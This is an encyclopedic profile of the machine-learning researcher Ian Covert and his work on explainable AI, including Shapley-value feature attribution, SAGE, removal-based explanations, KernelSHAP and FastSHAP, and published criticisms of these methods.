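# Ian Covert: career and research in explainable machine learning

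## Education, collaborators and present post

Ian Covert is a machine-learning researcher who works on explainable AI, which studies why trained models produce the outputs they do. Most of Covert's papers are about scoring how much each input influenced a model, computing those scores quickly, or deciding which inputs and training examples are worth collecting. Covert received a PhD from the University of Washington in 2023 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford.

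Covert's latest recorded post is at OpenAI. The evidence is one line on Covert's website, "currently a researcher at OpenAI", in a copy from 18 January 2026 on an unrelated host. The heading above it still reads "Postdoctoral Researcher" at Stanford, but is probably out of date, since the text below refers to Stanford in the past tense. Covert gives no start date, team or duties.

### From Columbia to OpenAI

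Covert started in neuroscience, doing computational research as an undergraduate at Columbia University in the laboratory of Liam Paninski, whom the university lists as a professor of statistics and neuroscience. Covert also mentions internships as a quantitative researcher at Goldman Sachs and Citadel Securities, and working with Jiening Zhan and Ming Jack Po as a student researcher at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Covert gives no dates for these positions.

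The first dated entry for Covert at Washington is a winter 2019 position as a teaching assistant for a course on convex optimization. Su-In Lee, a professor in the university's computer science school, advised Covert's PhD, and Covert also worked there with Emily Fox. Some of the work from these years is not strictly about explanation. Covert's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, includes a much-bookmarked program that uses neural networks to find Granger causality, which means testing whether the past of one time series helps to predict another. A 2019 paper by Covert and colleagues was about detecting seizures automatically.

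Covert submitted the dissertation in 2023 and went on to a postdoc at Stanford, with James Zou and Tatsunori Hashimoto as joint advisers. The website doesn't date the postdoc either, but its rough dates can be inferred from ML Anthology's bibliography page *Covert, Ian Connick*, which lists papers with both advisers at major conferences in 2024 and 2025. Covert kept ties to Washington after the degree, and wrote a 2024 paper on speeding up attribution with Chanwoo Kim, both Stanford advisers and Lee, the doctoral adviser.

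### The problem in Su-In Lee's laboratory

Lee leads the AIMS Lab, which works on AI for biology and medicine and on explanation methods for their own sake. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Course introduction*, illustrate the problem these methods address with two programs a bank might run. The first sorts customers into a rewards scheme, giving platinum status to those with savings above one threshold and gold to those above a lower one. A person wrote these rules, and anyone can read them. The second estimates a loan applicant's risk of default from savings, age, income, job, home ownership and other factors, and rejects the applicant if the risk is too high. A training algorithm fitted the rule for estimating risk to past data. If the result is a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees, it is called a black-box model, because a person can print out every number in it and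 still not know why a particular customer got a particular answer.

In medicine, a model may predict that a patient's kidneys will fail or that a tumour will respond to a certain drug, and the doctor wants to know what in the patient's record led to the prediction. A biologist may not care about the prediction and may want the model only to find which genes are associated with a disease. Covert and Lee list other uses for explanations, including diagnosing a model's failures, auditing it for unwanted dependencies, and telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

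In one of the lab's own audits, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Lee (2021) examined published AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that many relied on "shortcuts" instead of signs of disease. Covert and Lee (2022) use the study as a teaching case in *XAI in industry*. They describe a model that depended on laterality markers, which distinguish left from right on an X-ray film, because the markers leaked information about the diagnosis. Accuracy figures alone would not have exposed this dependence.

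The usual answer is a feature attribution. A feature is a single input, such as a patient's age or the expression level of one gene, and an attribution scores each feature's influence. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Feature importance explanations*, separate this from feature selection, which returns a short list of important features without scores. They also distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction (such as why a bank refused a particular applicant), from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour across a whole dataset (such as what drives the bank's credit decisions overall).

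### The Shapley value and SHAP

Scoring features fairly is hard because features work together. For example, a model with two features, A and B, might output 10 with neither, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone, and 60 with both. The difficulty is deciding how much of the rise from 10 to 60 to credit to A.

Suppose we add the features one at a time. If A comes first, it raises the output from 10 to 30, contributing 20, and B then raises it from 30 to 60, contributing 30. If B comes first, B contributes 10 and A contributes 40. Averaged over the two orders, A contributes (20 + 40)/2 = 30 and B contributes (30 + 10)/2 = 20. These add up to 50, the total change in the output.

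More obvious scoring rules don't add up to 50. Scoring each feature by what it adds on its own gives 20 and 10, which is 20 too few. Scoring each by how much the output drops when only that feature is missing gives 40 and 30, which is 20 too many. The 20 points appear only when A and B are both present, and averaging over the orders splits them evenly between the two features.

This average is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, published it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its members, and had no thought of machine learning. Write $D$ for the set of $d$ players and $v(S)$ for what a group $S$ of them achieves. The credit for player $i$ is then

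$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds when it joins the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two players, each fraction is one half, which gives the plain averages above.

Part of the appeal is a uniqueness theorem. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, set out four conditions on a fair division:

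- The credits add up to the total change (efficiency).
- Two players who always contribute the same amount get the same credit (symmetry).
- A player who never contributes anything gets zero (null player).
- If two games combine in a weighted sum, so do the credits (linearity).

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four.

To carry this over to a model, treat the features as players and the model's output as the proceeds. Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin did something of the kind in 2001, and other researchers followed, but the idea became popular with SHAP (short for "Shapley additive explanations"), which Scott Lundberg and Lee presented in 2017. SHAP explains single predictions. For a patient $x$ and a set $S$ of known features, it takes the value of the group to be the model's expected output given those features alone:

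$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

When no features are known, this is the model's average prediction. The attributions account for the difference between that average and the prediction for this patient.

Much of Covert's research starts from two difficulties with the method. First, the uniqueness theorem guarantees a fair split of a given game $v$ but doesn't specify how to choose $v$, and there is no single obvious answer to what a loan model "would output" without knowing the applicant's income. Second, the formula runs over every subset of the features, so the computation roughly doubles with each feature added. Covert and Lee put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features, or about a million subsets, while a gene-expression dataset has thousands of features.

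### Collaborators

Lee is Covert's most frequent co-author. ML Anthology's entry for *Covert, Ian* lists seven papers from 2020 to 2024, and Lee co-wrote six of them. Covert wrote the other, a 2023 paper on generating text prompts for image classification, with Sarah Pratt, Rosanne Liu and Ali Farhadi.

Lundberg brought SHAP and experience of using explanations in hospitals. In 2018 Lundberg, Lee and colleagues published Prescience, a system that warns anaesthetists of low blood oxygen in the next five minutes of an operation and displays the reasons for the warning. Covert and Lee report that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of such events, Prescience could anticipate 43% by itself, which is evidence for its predictions more than for its explanations. By 2020 Lundberg was at Microsoft Research, according to the affiliations in *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature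 Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. In the paper it accompanies, Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE, a global counterpart to SHAP. They also wrote the 2021 paper that sets out a common framework for explanation by removing features.

Hugh Chen, another of Lee's doctoral students, worked on the algorithms that make Shapley values practical to compute and was first author of a 2022 survey of them. Chen also led the teaching on the main alternative to the lab's approach, which is to use models that people can understand directly instead of black boxes. *Inherently interpretable models* (Chen, Covert and Lee, 2022) takes three possible meanings of "interpretable" from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton: that a person could work through the whole model by hand, that each of its parts makes sense separately, or that the training procedure is well understood. A model can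 meet one of these definitions and fail another, which complicates the advice to use an interpretable model.

At the University of Washington, Covert and Lee worked with Neil Jethani and Rajesh Ranganath of New York University on FastSHAP, a neural network that learns to produce Shapley values directly. Jethani was the paper's first author. At Stanford, Amirata Ghorbani and Zou had already used Shapley values to measure the worth of each training example in *Data Shapley* (2019), treating examples instead of features as the players. Covert's work with Zou and Hashimoto on valuing individual data points builds on that paper.

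### The dissertation

The PhD thesis, *Transparent Machine Learning* (Covert, 2023), brings together the Washington work. Covert starts from a trade-off in black-box models, which dominate because they perform better but let people see little of how they reach their predictions. Covert wants more transparency because some applications require an understanding of how a model makes its decisions, developers need to debug their models, and scientists use prediction only as a means of learning something from the data.

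The thesis has three parts. One is a framework that covers many existing explanation methods and relates them to information theory and model robustness. Another is a set of techniques for computing Shapley values faster. The third is about feature selection with deep networks, including unsupervised selection, which has no labels to predict, and adaptive selection, which chooses each feature based on what the earlier ones showed. Covert says that many of the ideas came from problems in computational biology and medicine, but he presents them as general tools.

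The opening trade-off is the premise most open to dispute. If a simple model does as well on a given task, there is much less reason to explain a complicated one after the fact, at least for the people affected by its decisions. The scientific reason depends less on this premise, since a researcher can use a black box to search for patterns and then check them by other means. In one example from Lee's group, Nicasia Beebe-Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) used attributions to find previously unknown links between immune-response genes and the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease, which differed between men and women.

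### The 2022 course and its lecture on regulation

In spring 2022, a year before finishing the thesis, Covert taught a ten-week course on explainable AI with Lee. Chen and Chris Lin, another doctoral student, were also on the teaching team. Most of the 50 participants were working engineers. Covert and Lee counted 22 from Microsoft, six from Amazon and four from Boeing, with a median of four and a half years in full-time work. Each class lasted almost three hours and began with a discussion of a research paper, which students led later in the term. The questions for every paper included whether the method seemed technically sound and whether the students could use it in their jobs.

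Three of the ten lectures covered feature importance. The others covered methods for evaluating explanations, inherently interpretable models, explanations based on concepts or training examples, and collaboration between people and AI. The amount of mathematics in the first homework evidently surprised students, because Covert and Lee answered a question about it in the next class, saying they wanted students to "truly understand" the tools. Washington continued to offer the subject, and its electrical and computer engineering department (UW ECE, 2023) advertised a graduate course on it for the following spring.

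Covert's public work comes closest to AI governance in the last class. Covert and Lee had hoped to present case studies from companies, but the companies could not share details for legal reasons, so the class covered the law instead. The main example was American lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific main reason or explain the right to ask for it. Days before the class, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that supervises consumer lending, had reminded lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this duty. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, also has wording that suggests a right to an explanation, though lawyers disagree over how far it goes.

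A score for each feature seems a natural way to meet such a duty, and Covert and Lee cite a 2022 white paper from FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, with encouraging results for SHAP in these notices. They then ask a class whether regulators can enforce how companies explain their decisions or which algorithms they use to do so, and whether a company can satisfy the law with an explanation that is vague or that hides a model's reliance on stand-ins for race. They leave both questions open and do not argue for a policy.

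## Explaining a model by removing its inputs

### SAGE and predictive power

SHAP explains one prediction at a time, but a biologist looking for disease genes wants to know which features matter overall. Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed SAGE ("Shapley additive global importance") in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). Like SHAP, SAGE averages over the orders in which features can be added, but it divides up the model's predictive power over a whole dataset instead of a single output.

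Predictive power here means the reduction in error that a set of features brings. Write $\ell$ for the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions of the true answer $Y$, and $f_S(X_S)$ for the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The value of the set is

$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

The first term is the average loss when every case gets the same prediction, the model's mean output. The second is the average loss when the features in $S$ are available. The SAGE scores add up to the model's total improvement over that constant prediction.

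A common shortcut is to average the absolute values of SHAP scores over many predictions. This measures how much a feature changes the output, whether or not the change makes the output more accurate. If a model has overfitted to patients' ID numbers, the ID will have a large average SHAP score, but on new patients its SAGE score will be around zero or negative. SAGE scores equal an average of SHAP scores if SHAP explains the loss instead of the output, but computing them that way took 100 to 10,000 times more runs of the model than SAGE's own sampling method.

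To check the scores, Covert and colleagues chose several thousand subsets of features in each of five datasets and trained a new model on each subset. They then measured how well the summed scores of the included features correlated with the new model's performance. SAGE came first on three datasets and second on two, but it never led by more than about 0.002. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, for example, its correlation was 0.994, against 0.992 for permutation tests, which shuffle one feature's values among the cases and measure how much the model's performance drops. Feature ablation, which retrains the model without one feature at a time, did poorly. Its correlation was 0.26 on credit data and −0.45 on images of handwritten digits, where losing one pixel makes almost no difference because its neighbours carry the same information. The experiment is therefore good evidence against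 ablation, but it gives only weak support for choosing SAGE over the simpler permutation test.

SAGE's definition fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones (conditional removal). Its algorithm instead draws them from the dataset without regard to the known ones (marginal removal), because this is much easier. Covert and colleagues called this approximation undesirable and hoped later work would make it unnecessary.

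### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee built a general framework around such decisions in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. They found that 26 existing methods, many of which looked unrelated, all simulate the absence of features and measure what changes. They compare this approach to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which finds a cause by comparing cases with and without it.

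Three choices define a removal-based explanation. The first is how to remove a feature, since most models can't run with a missing input. The second is which behaviour to measure, such as one prediction or the loss over a dataset. The third is how to summarize the results for all the feature subsets in a readable form. The table places five methods in this scheme. Occlusion covers parts of an image, and LIME fits a simple additive model to the outputs for many altered copies of an input.

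| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Conditional in theory, usually marginal in practice | One prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME | Default values for images, random replacements for tables | One prediction | Coefficients of the additive model |
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Loss over the dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
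| SAGE | Conditional in theory, marginal in practice | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |

The third choice makes a large difference in the earlier example, where the model outputs 10 with neither feature, 30 with only A, 20 with only B and 60 with both. Removing one feature at a time, as occlusion does, gives A 40 and B 30, which add up to more than the total change of 50. RISE, a method for images, averages the output over all subsets that include the feature, which gives A (30 + 60)/2 = 45 and B (20 + 60)/2 = 40. Because RISE averages outputs rather than changes in output, even a feature that does nothing gets a positive score here. The Shapley value gives A 30 and B 20, which add up to 50.

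Covert and colleagues proved that, without the usual penalty on large coefficients, LIME's additive model can reproduce either the one-at-a-time scores or the Shapley values, depending on how heavily it weights subsets of each size. They prefer the Shapley value because it accounts for interactions and adds up to the total. They also cite a user study in which people found SHAP's charts harder to understand than simpler explanations.

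### Eighty combinations compared

Since the three choices are independent, researchers can combine them freely. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new, on three tasks: predicting income from census data, recognizing handwritten digits, and classifying breast tumours by gene expression. For conditional removal, they used a surrogate, a second model trained to match the first one's outputs when some features are hidden.

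On the census data, the marginal and conditional versions gave fairly similar explanations, while default values and uniformly random replacements gave very different ones. Separate models trained on every subset of the 12 features served as the best available stand-in for true conditional removal. The surrogate came closest to these models on average, though it occasionally made large errors.

The digit experiment exposed a problem with how researchers evaluate explanations. A standard test deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's loss rises, but the tester has to choose how to delete them. When the test replaced pixels with zeros, Shapley values based on zeros scored 10.3 and those based on the surrogate scored 4.4 (higher is better). When the test used the surrogate instead, they scored 0.5 and 3.2, respectively. Each explanation scored higher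 than the other when the test used its removal method, so a published ranking of explanation methods may show little more than which one removes pixels most like the test does.

For the tumour task, Covert and his co-authors used a more independent test. They trained new models on each method's top gene, top two genes, and so on up to 20. Shapley values with the surrogate, which is roughly SAGE, gave the lowest average loss. This favours conditional removal for finding informative genes, although the dataset had only 510 patients and the test used 100 randomly chosen genes.

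### The argument for conditional removal

Covert and colleagues also argue for conditional removal on principle. The argument has four premises:

1. A classifier's output estimates the probability of each answer given all the features.
2. Its output with some features missing should estimate the probability of each answer given the remaining ones.
3. The estimates for different subsets should be consistent with one another under the laws of probability, for some distribution of the data.
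4. That distribution should be the real one.

By the law of total probability, the chance of an answer given income alone is the average of its chances given income and age, weighted by how likely each age is at that income. Under the first three premises, the only way to remove features is therefore to average the output over the missing values, weighted by their probability given the known ones. The fourth premise is necessary because using default values also satisfies the first three, if we imagine a world in which every feature always has its default value.

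Conditional removal also connects the scores to information theory. Suppose that the model is the best possible one and that the loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. The predictive power of a set $S$ is then its mutual information with the answer, $I(Y; X_S)$, and adding feature $i$ increases it by

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$$

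Conditional mutual information measures how much a new feature is expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer, given what is already known. For an optimal model, a SAGE score is a weighted average of these reductions. Real models are not optimal, so the relationship is approximate, but it gives scientists some reason to read the scores as information about a disease as well as about the model.

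The second premise is the easiest to reject, as a very small model shows. Let the model output $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, and let $x_2$ always be an exact copy of $x_1$, with both equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. For an input where both are +1, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
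| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Under conditional removal, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output is 1. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so each gets 1/2 when averaged over the two orders. Under marginal removal, $x_2$ gives no information about $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The equal split is reasonable if we want to know what information predicts the output, but wrong if we want to know what the program uses, because the program never reads $x_2$.

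### The argument for marginal removal

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used nearly the same example to argue that conditional removal is a mistake. They treat the inputs as causes of the output and distinguish facts about a person from the numbers typed into the program. Learning that someone has a high income changes what we expect their age to be, but typing a high income into the program doesn't change the age field. They conclude that to measure the effect of one input, we should set it and let the others vary as they normally do, which is marginal removal. The argument doesn't depend on how income and age affect each other in the world, because the only causal system in question is the program.

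The Shapley value guarantees that a player who contributes nothing to the game gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that this guarantee still holds under conditional removal. Although the model ignores $x_2$, knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output, so it contributes to the game. They also observe that parts of SHAP's software already used marginal removal as an approximation, and they wanted to stop people from replacing it with conditional removal as a supposed improvement.

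In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied that each method suits a different purpose. Lundberg and Lee co-authored this paper too. To illustrate being true to the model, the team trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each method, then changed as many as ten of them, one after another, to the mean across applicants. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was all but guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is how much the output falls when the feature moves to the mean.

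Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using a linear model that did not include body mass index. Conditional removal still gave some importance to body mass index, because body mass index correlates with waist size and other features in the model. This could help an auditor who suspects that a lender's model leaves out race but uses stand-ins for it. But the score alone can't show whether the model exploits the correlation or merely has inputs that happen to correlate with race.

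The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. Covert and colleagues concede that marginal removal may be better for users who care about the model's mechanism. The remaining case for conditional removal is strongest in science, where researchers use the model only to learn about the data.

### Sensitivity to small changes

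A weakness of marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = -1$ in the copied-feature example. A second model that outputs $11x_1 - 10x_2$ makes the same predictions as the first on all real data, because the two features are always equal. Marginal removal scores the features 11 and −10 for this model, while conditional removal still gives 1/2 each.

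Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turned this kind of observation into general bounds. Lin and Covert contributed equally to the paper. For two models $f$ and $f'$ with $d$ features, they proved that the Shapley scores $\phi$ satisfy

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\max|f-f'|$$

The maximum is over all possible inputs with marginal removal, but only over realistic ones with conditional removal. Under conditional removal, two models that agree on all real data must therefore get the same scores. This difference helps explain an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020, in which a model hides its reliance on a sensitive feature by behaving differently on unrealistic inputs. A dishonest lender could use the attack to pass an audit based on marginal removal.

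For small changes to the input, marginal removal and default values have the advantage instead. If the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, the scores change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ per unit with either of these methods. With conditional removal, the limit is $2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM)$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features shift as the known ones change. $M$ is zero for independent features and can be very large for features that nearly duplicate each other.

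Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. With 100 features, for example, the factor $2\sqrt{d}$ is 20. The proofs also assume exact conditional removal, which nobody can carry out on real data. In practice, they suggest using weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small, because it made the scores more stable in their experiments.

### Objections to Shapley-based scores

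Some criticisms apply no matter how the features are removed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attribution scores can tell a user how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise a loan applicant's score. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose attribution scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and which treat features separately when the model does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, it proves that no rule for interpreting these attribution scores can be guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing.

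A model with a single feature shows why. Its one score must equal the prediction minus the average, whether the output is rising or falling at that point. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who made this mistake in a study of clinical trials. The researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial, but the theorem does not support that inference.

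One reply is that Shapley values compare a prediction with an average and were never meant to describe slopes. This is sound, but it rules out a use that many people make of SHAP. Another reply is that the theorem is about the worst case and excludes linear models, like the one in the LendingClub experiment. This is weaker, because Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They propose stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, for instance by changing the income and running it again. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports a different remedy, which is to score groups of features. It proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that group scores can succeed.

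A second criticism is that exact SHAP scores can mislead even about which features matter. *The Explanation Game* (2025) constructs models in which the only influential features score zero and the others get nonzero scores. Two yes-or-no inputs are enough. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 4 if $x_2 = 0$ and 0 if $x_2 = 1$. All four input combinations are equally likely, and we want to explain the output of 1 when both features are 1. Here $x_1$ alone determines the output, so changing $x_2$ would make no difference.

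The average output is 1.5. It becomes 1 if we learn $x_1$ first and 0.5 if we learn $x_2$ first, and it ends at 1 once we know both. So $x_1$ contributes −0.5 in one order and +0.5 in the other, which average to a score of zero. The score of $x_2$ is −0.5. Since the features are independent, conditional and marginal removal give the same result, so choosing between them can't fix the problem.

A defender can say that the scores correctly measure how learning an input's value changes the expected output. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ lowers that expectation, because it rules out the 4, while the two effects of $x_1$ cancel. But then a zero does not mean "unimportant", which is how most people would read it. One could also object that the models are contrived. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) partly answers this with examples whose inputs and outputs vary continuously,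 though neither kind of example can show how often trained models behave this way.

The Shapley value also gives credit to redundant features. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the answer directly, with equal random noise at each step. Once we know $X_3$, the other two add nothing. Yet of the 3 units of variance that the features explain, the Shapley value gives 11/6 to $X_3$ and 7/6 to $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. A rule for sharing credit should do this, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are informative when $X_3$ is missing, but it makes picking the highest scores an unreliable way to choose a small set of features. Covert's work on feature selection uses conditional mutual information directly.

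Two runs of SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces this to randomness in sampling feature subsets, in choosing background data to fill in missing features, and in training the model. The first two cause approximation errors, because the Shapley value is unique once the model, the input and the value function are fixed. More sampling reduces these errors, and Covert and colleagues built SAGE to report its uncertainty and stop sampling when this is small enough. More sampling does not remove differences caused by training. If retraining on the same data produces a model that makes similar predictions but relies on features differently, the two models' explanations can both be correct and still disagree.

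## Training networks on masked inputs: faster Shapley values and better image models

### Shapley values as a regression

More sampling makes Shapley value estimates more stable, but every sample requires another run of the model. An exact calculation covers all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, which is 1,048,576 subsets for 20 features and about $10^{59}$ for an image cut into 196 patches. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the problem is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists don't expect a fast exact method that works for every model.

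*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) surveys 24 algorithms for getting around this problem. Some are fast because they exploit the structure of one kind of model, such as a linear model or a set of decision trees. Others work with any model but rely on random sampling, so they trade speed against accuracy. Most of Covert's own algorithms are for this harder, general case.

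The best-known general method is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP. It relies on a 1988 result by Abraham Charnes and colleagues, who showed that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression. Give each feature a score $\beta_i$, and predict the value of a subset by adding up the scores of its members. The Shapley values are the scores that minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Big(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Big)^2$$

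while adding up to the total change, $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$. In the earlier example with two features, A alone raises the output by 20, B alone raises it by 10, and the scores must add up to 50. The best compromise overshoots both by the same amount, which gives 30 and 20, the Shapley values.

KernelSHAP saves time by fitting the regression to a random sample of subsets. But users couldn't tell how many subsets were enough or how far off the scores might be, and nobody had established whether the estimates were right on average. Covert and Lee worked on all three problems in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021.

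The regression's solution depends partly on how often each pair of features appears together in the sampled subsets. KernelSHAP estimates this frequency from the sample, but it can be calculated exactly from the sampling rule. Covert and Lee used the exact frequencies to build a version that is provably unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average. On four datasets, this version needed between 24 and 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. The original's bias was negligible, so they recommended keeping the original version.

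Their more useful change was to pair each subset the program draws with its complement, which contains all the other features. Each feature then appears exactly once in every pair, which removes some of the random variation from sampling. On average, this paired sampling made KernelSHAP nine times faster. Covert and Lee also found that the variance falls in proportion to the number of samples, so the program can estimate its own error, forecast how long it will take, and stop when the error is small enough. They also adapted the method to SAGE.

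### FastSHAP

Even the improved KernelSHAP starts its calculation over for each new prediction. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by amortization, which means training one network to predict Shapley values directly. Jethani, Mukund Sudarshan and Covert contributed equally to the paper, which was presented at the ICLR conference in 2022.

The method uses two networks besides the model it explains. One is a surrogate, like the one in the comparison of 80 combinations. It learns to match the original model's prediction for the complete input while random features are hidden from it. Its error is lowest when its output equals the result of exact conditional removal, and it needs only one run for each subset of features.

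The other network is the explainer, which takes a complete input $x$ and outputs a score for each feature and each possible answer $y$. One step of its training goes as follows:

1. Draw an input, an answer and a random subset $S$ of the features.
2. Run the surrogate to find how much the output changes when it receives $S$ instead of nothing.
3. Add up the explainer's scores for the features in $S$.
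4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference between the two numbers.

Over many steps, this minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the explainer's weights. For any one input, this is the KernelSHAP regression, and its only solution is the Shapley values. An explainer that minimized the loss for every input would therefore output exact Shapley values, although it never had any to copy. What it learns from one input also carries over to similar ones.

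The scores still have to add up to the total change. FastSHAP can enforce this by spreading any discrepancy evenly over the features. If the explainer gives A 34 and B 20 in the two-feature example, the sum is 4 too high, so the correction reduces them to 32 and 18. B's score becomes less accurate, but the total squared error falls from 16 to 8. Jethani and colleagues proved that the correction never increases this error.

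They first tested FastSHAP on tables of news, census and bankruptcy data. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to be as accurate as a single run of the explainer, and the best competing method needed 200 to 500. They then tested it on photographs from Imagenette, a set with ten kinds of object. FastSHAP explained 1,000 of them in about 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 18 hours.

These times leave out training, which took almost two and a half hours on Imagenette and eleven and a half on CIFAR-10, a larger set of small images. In the time training took, KernelSHAP could explain about 135 Imagenette images or 1,530 CIFAR-10 images, so someone who needs to explain only a few predictions would do better with KernelSHAP.

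FastSHAP's accuracy on images is less certain because calculating the true Shapley values was infeasible. Jethani and colleagues instead measured the classifier's accuracy as they removed the highest-scoring regions, and again as they added those regions, starting from nothing. The table compares FastSHAP with a version of KernelSHAP that uses the same surrogate.

| Average accuracy | FastSHAP | KernelSHAP with surrogate |
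|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, removing top regions (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, adding top regions (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette, removing top regions | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Imagenette, adding top regions | 0.79 | 0.82 |

FastSHAP is better at finding regions the classifier needs, but worse at finding regions that are enough on their own. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, so at least one of them must make sizeable errors, and these tests can't show which. The image version of FastSHAP also skipped the correction step, so its scores may not add up to the total change.

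### Explaining vision transformers

FastSHAP's image experiments used an older type of network. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) adapted the method to vision transformers in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, which appeared at ICLR in 2023. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, usually 196, that exchange information through a mechanism called attention. The program removes a patch by blocking all attention to it.

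With attention blocking alone, predictions held up while less than a quarter of the patches were missing, then grew steadily worse. Fine-tuning the classifier on randomly masked images fixed this, and it worked about equally well with zeros in place of the missing patches. Training on masked images evidently mattered more than the method of hiding patches.

The explainer is also a vision transformer, which starts from the weights of an existing one. Covert and colleagues restored the rule that scores must add up, and proved a bound on the average error:

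$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|_2\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would achieve, and $H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$, about 5.9 for 196 patches. As the loss approaches $\mathcal{L}^*$, its minimum, the error goes to zero. But computing $\mathcal{L}^*$ requires the true Shapley values, so although the bound justifies the training method, it can't be used to guarantee the accuracy of a particular explainer.

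They found the explainer about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 model runs per image. They also compared it with ten other explanation methods by deleting patches in order of importance and averaging the probability that the classifier still gave to the right answer. On X-rays of bones and joints, the average was 0.31 for their method, 0.54 for the best alternative and 0.85 for deleting patches at random. On Imagenette the lead was smaller, with 0.69 for their method and 0.78 for the best alternative.

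As in the earlier experiment with handwritten digits, the test favours methods that remove patches the same way it does, as Covert and colleagues' method does. Their method stayed ahead when they used a separately trained classifier for the test, but fell behind several alternatives when they retrained a classifier on images without the important patches. They think the classifier could still recognise an object, such as a dog, from the shape of the gap. When they removed the information about each patch's position, their method led again, at least when few patches were deleted.

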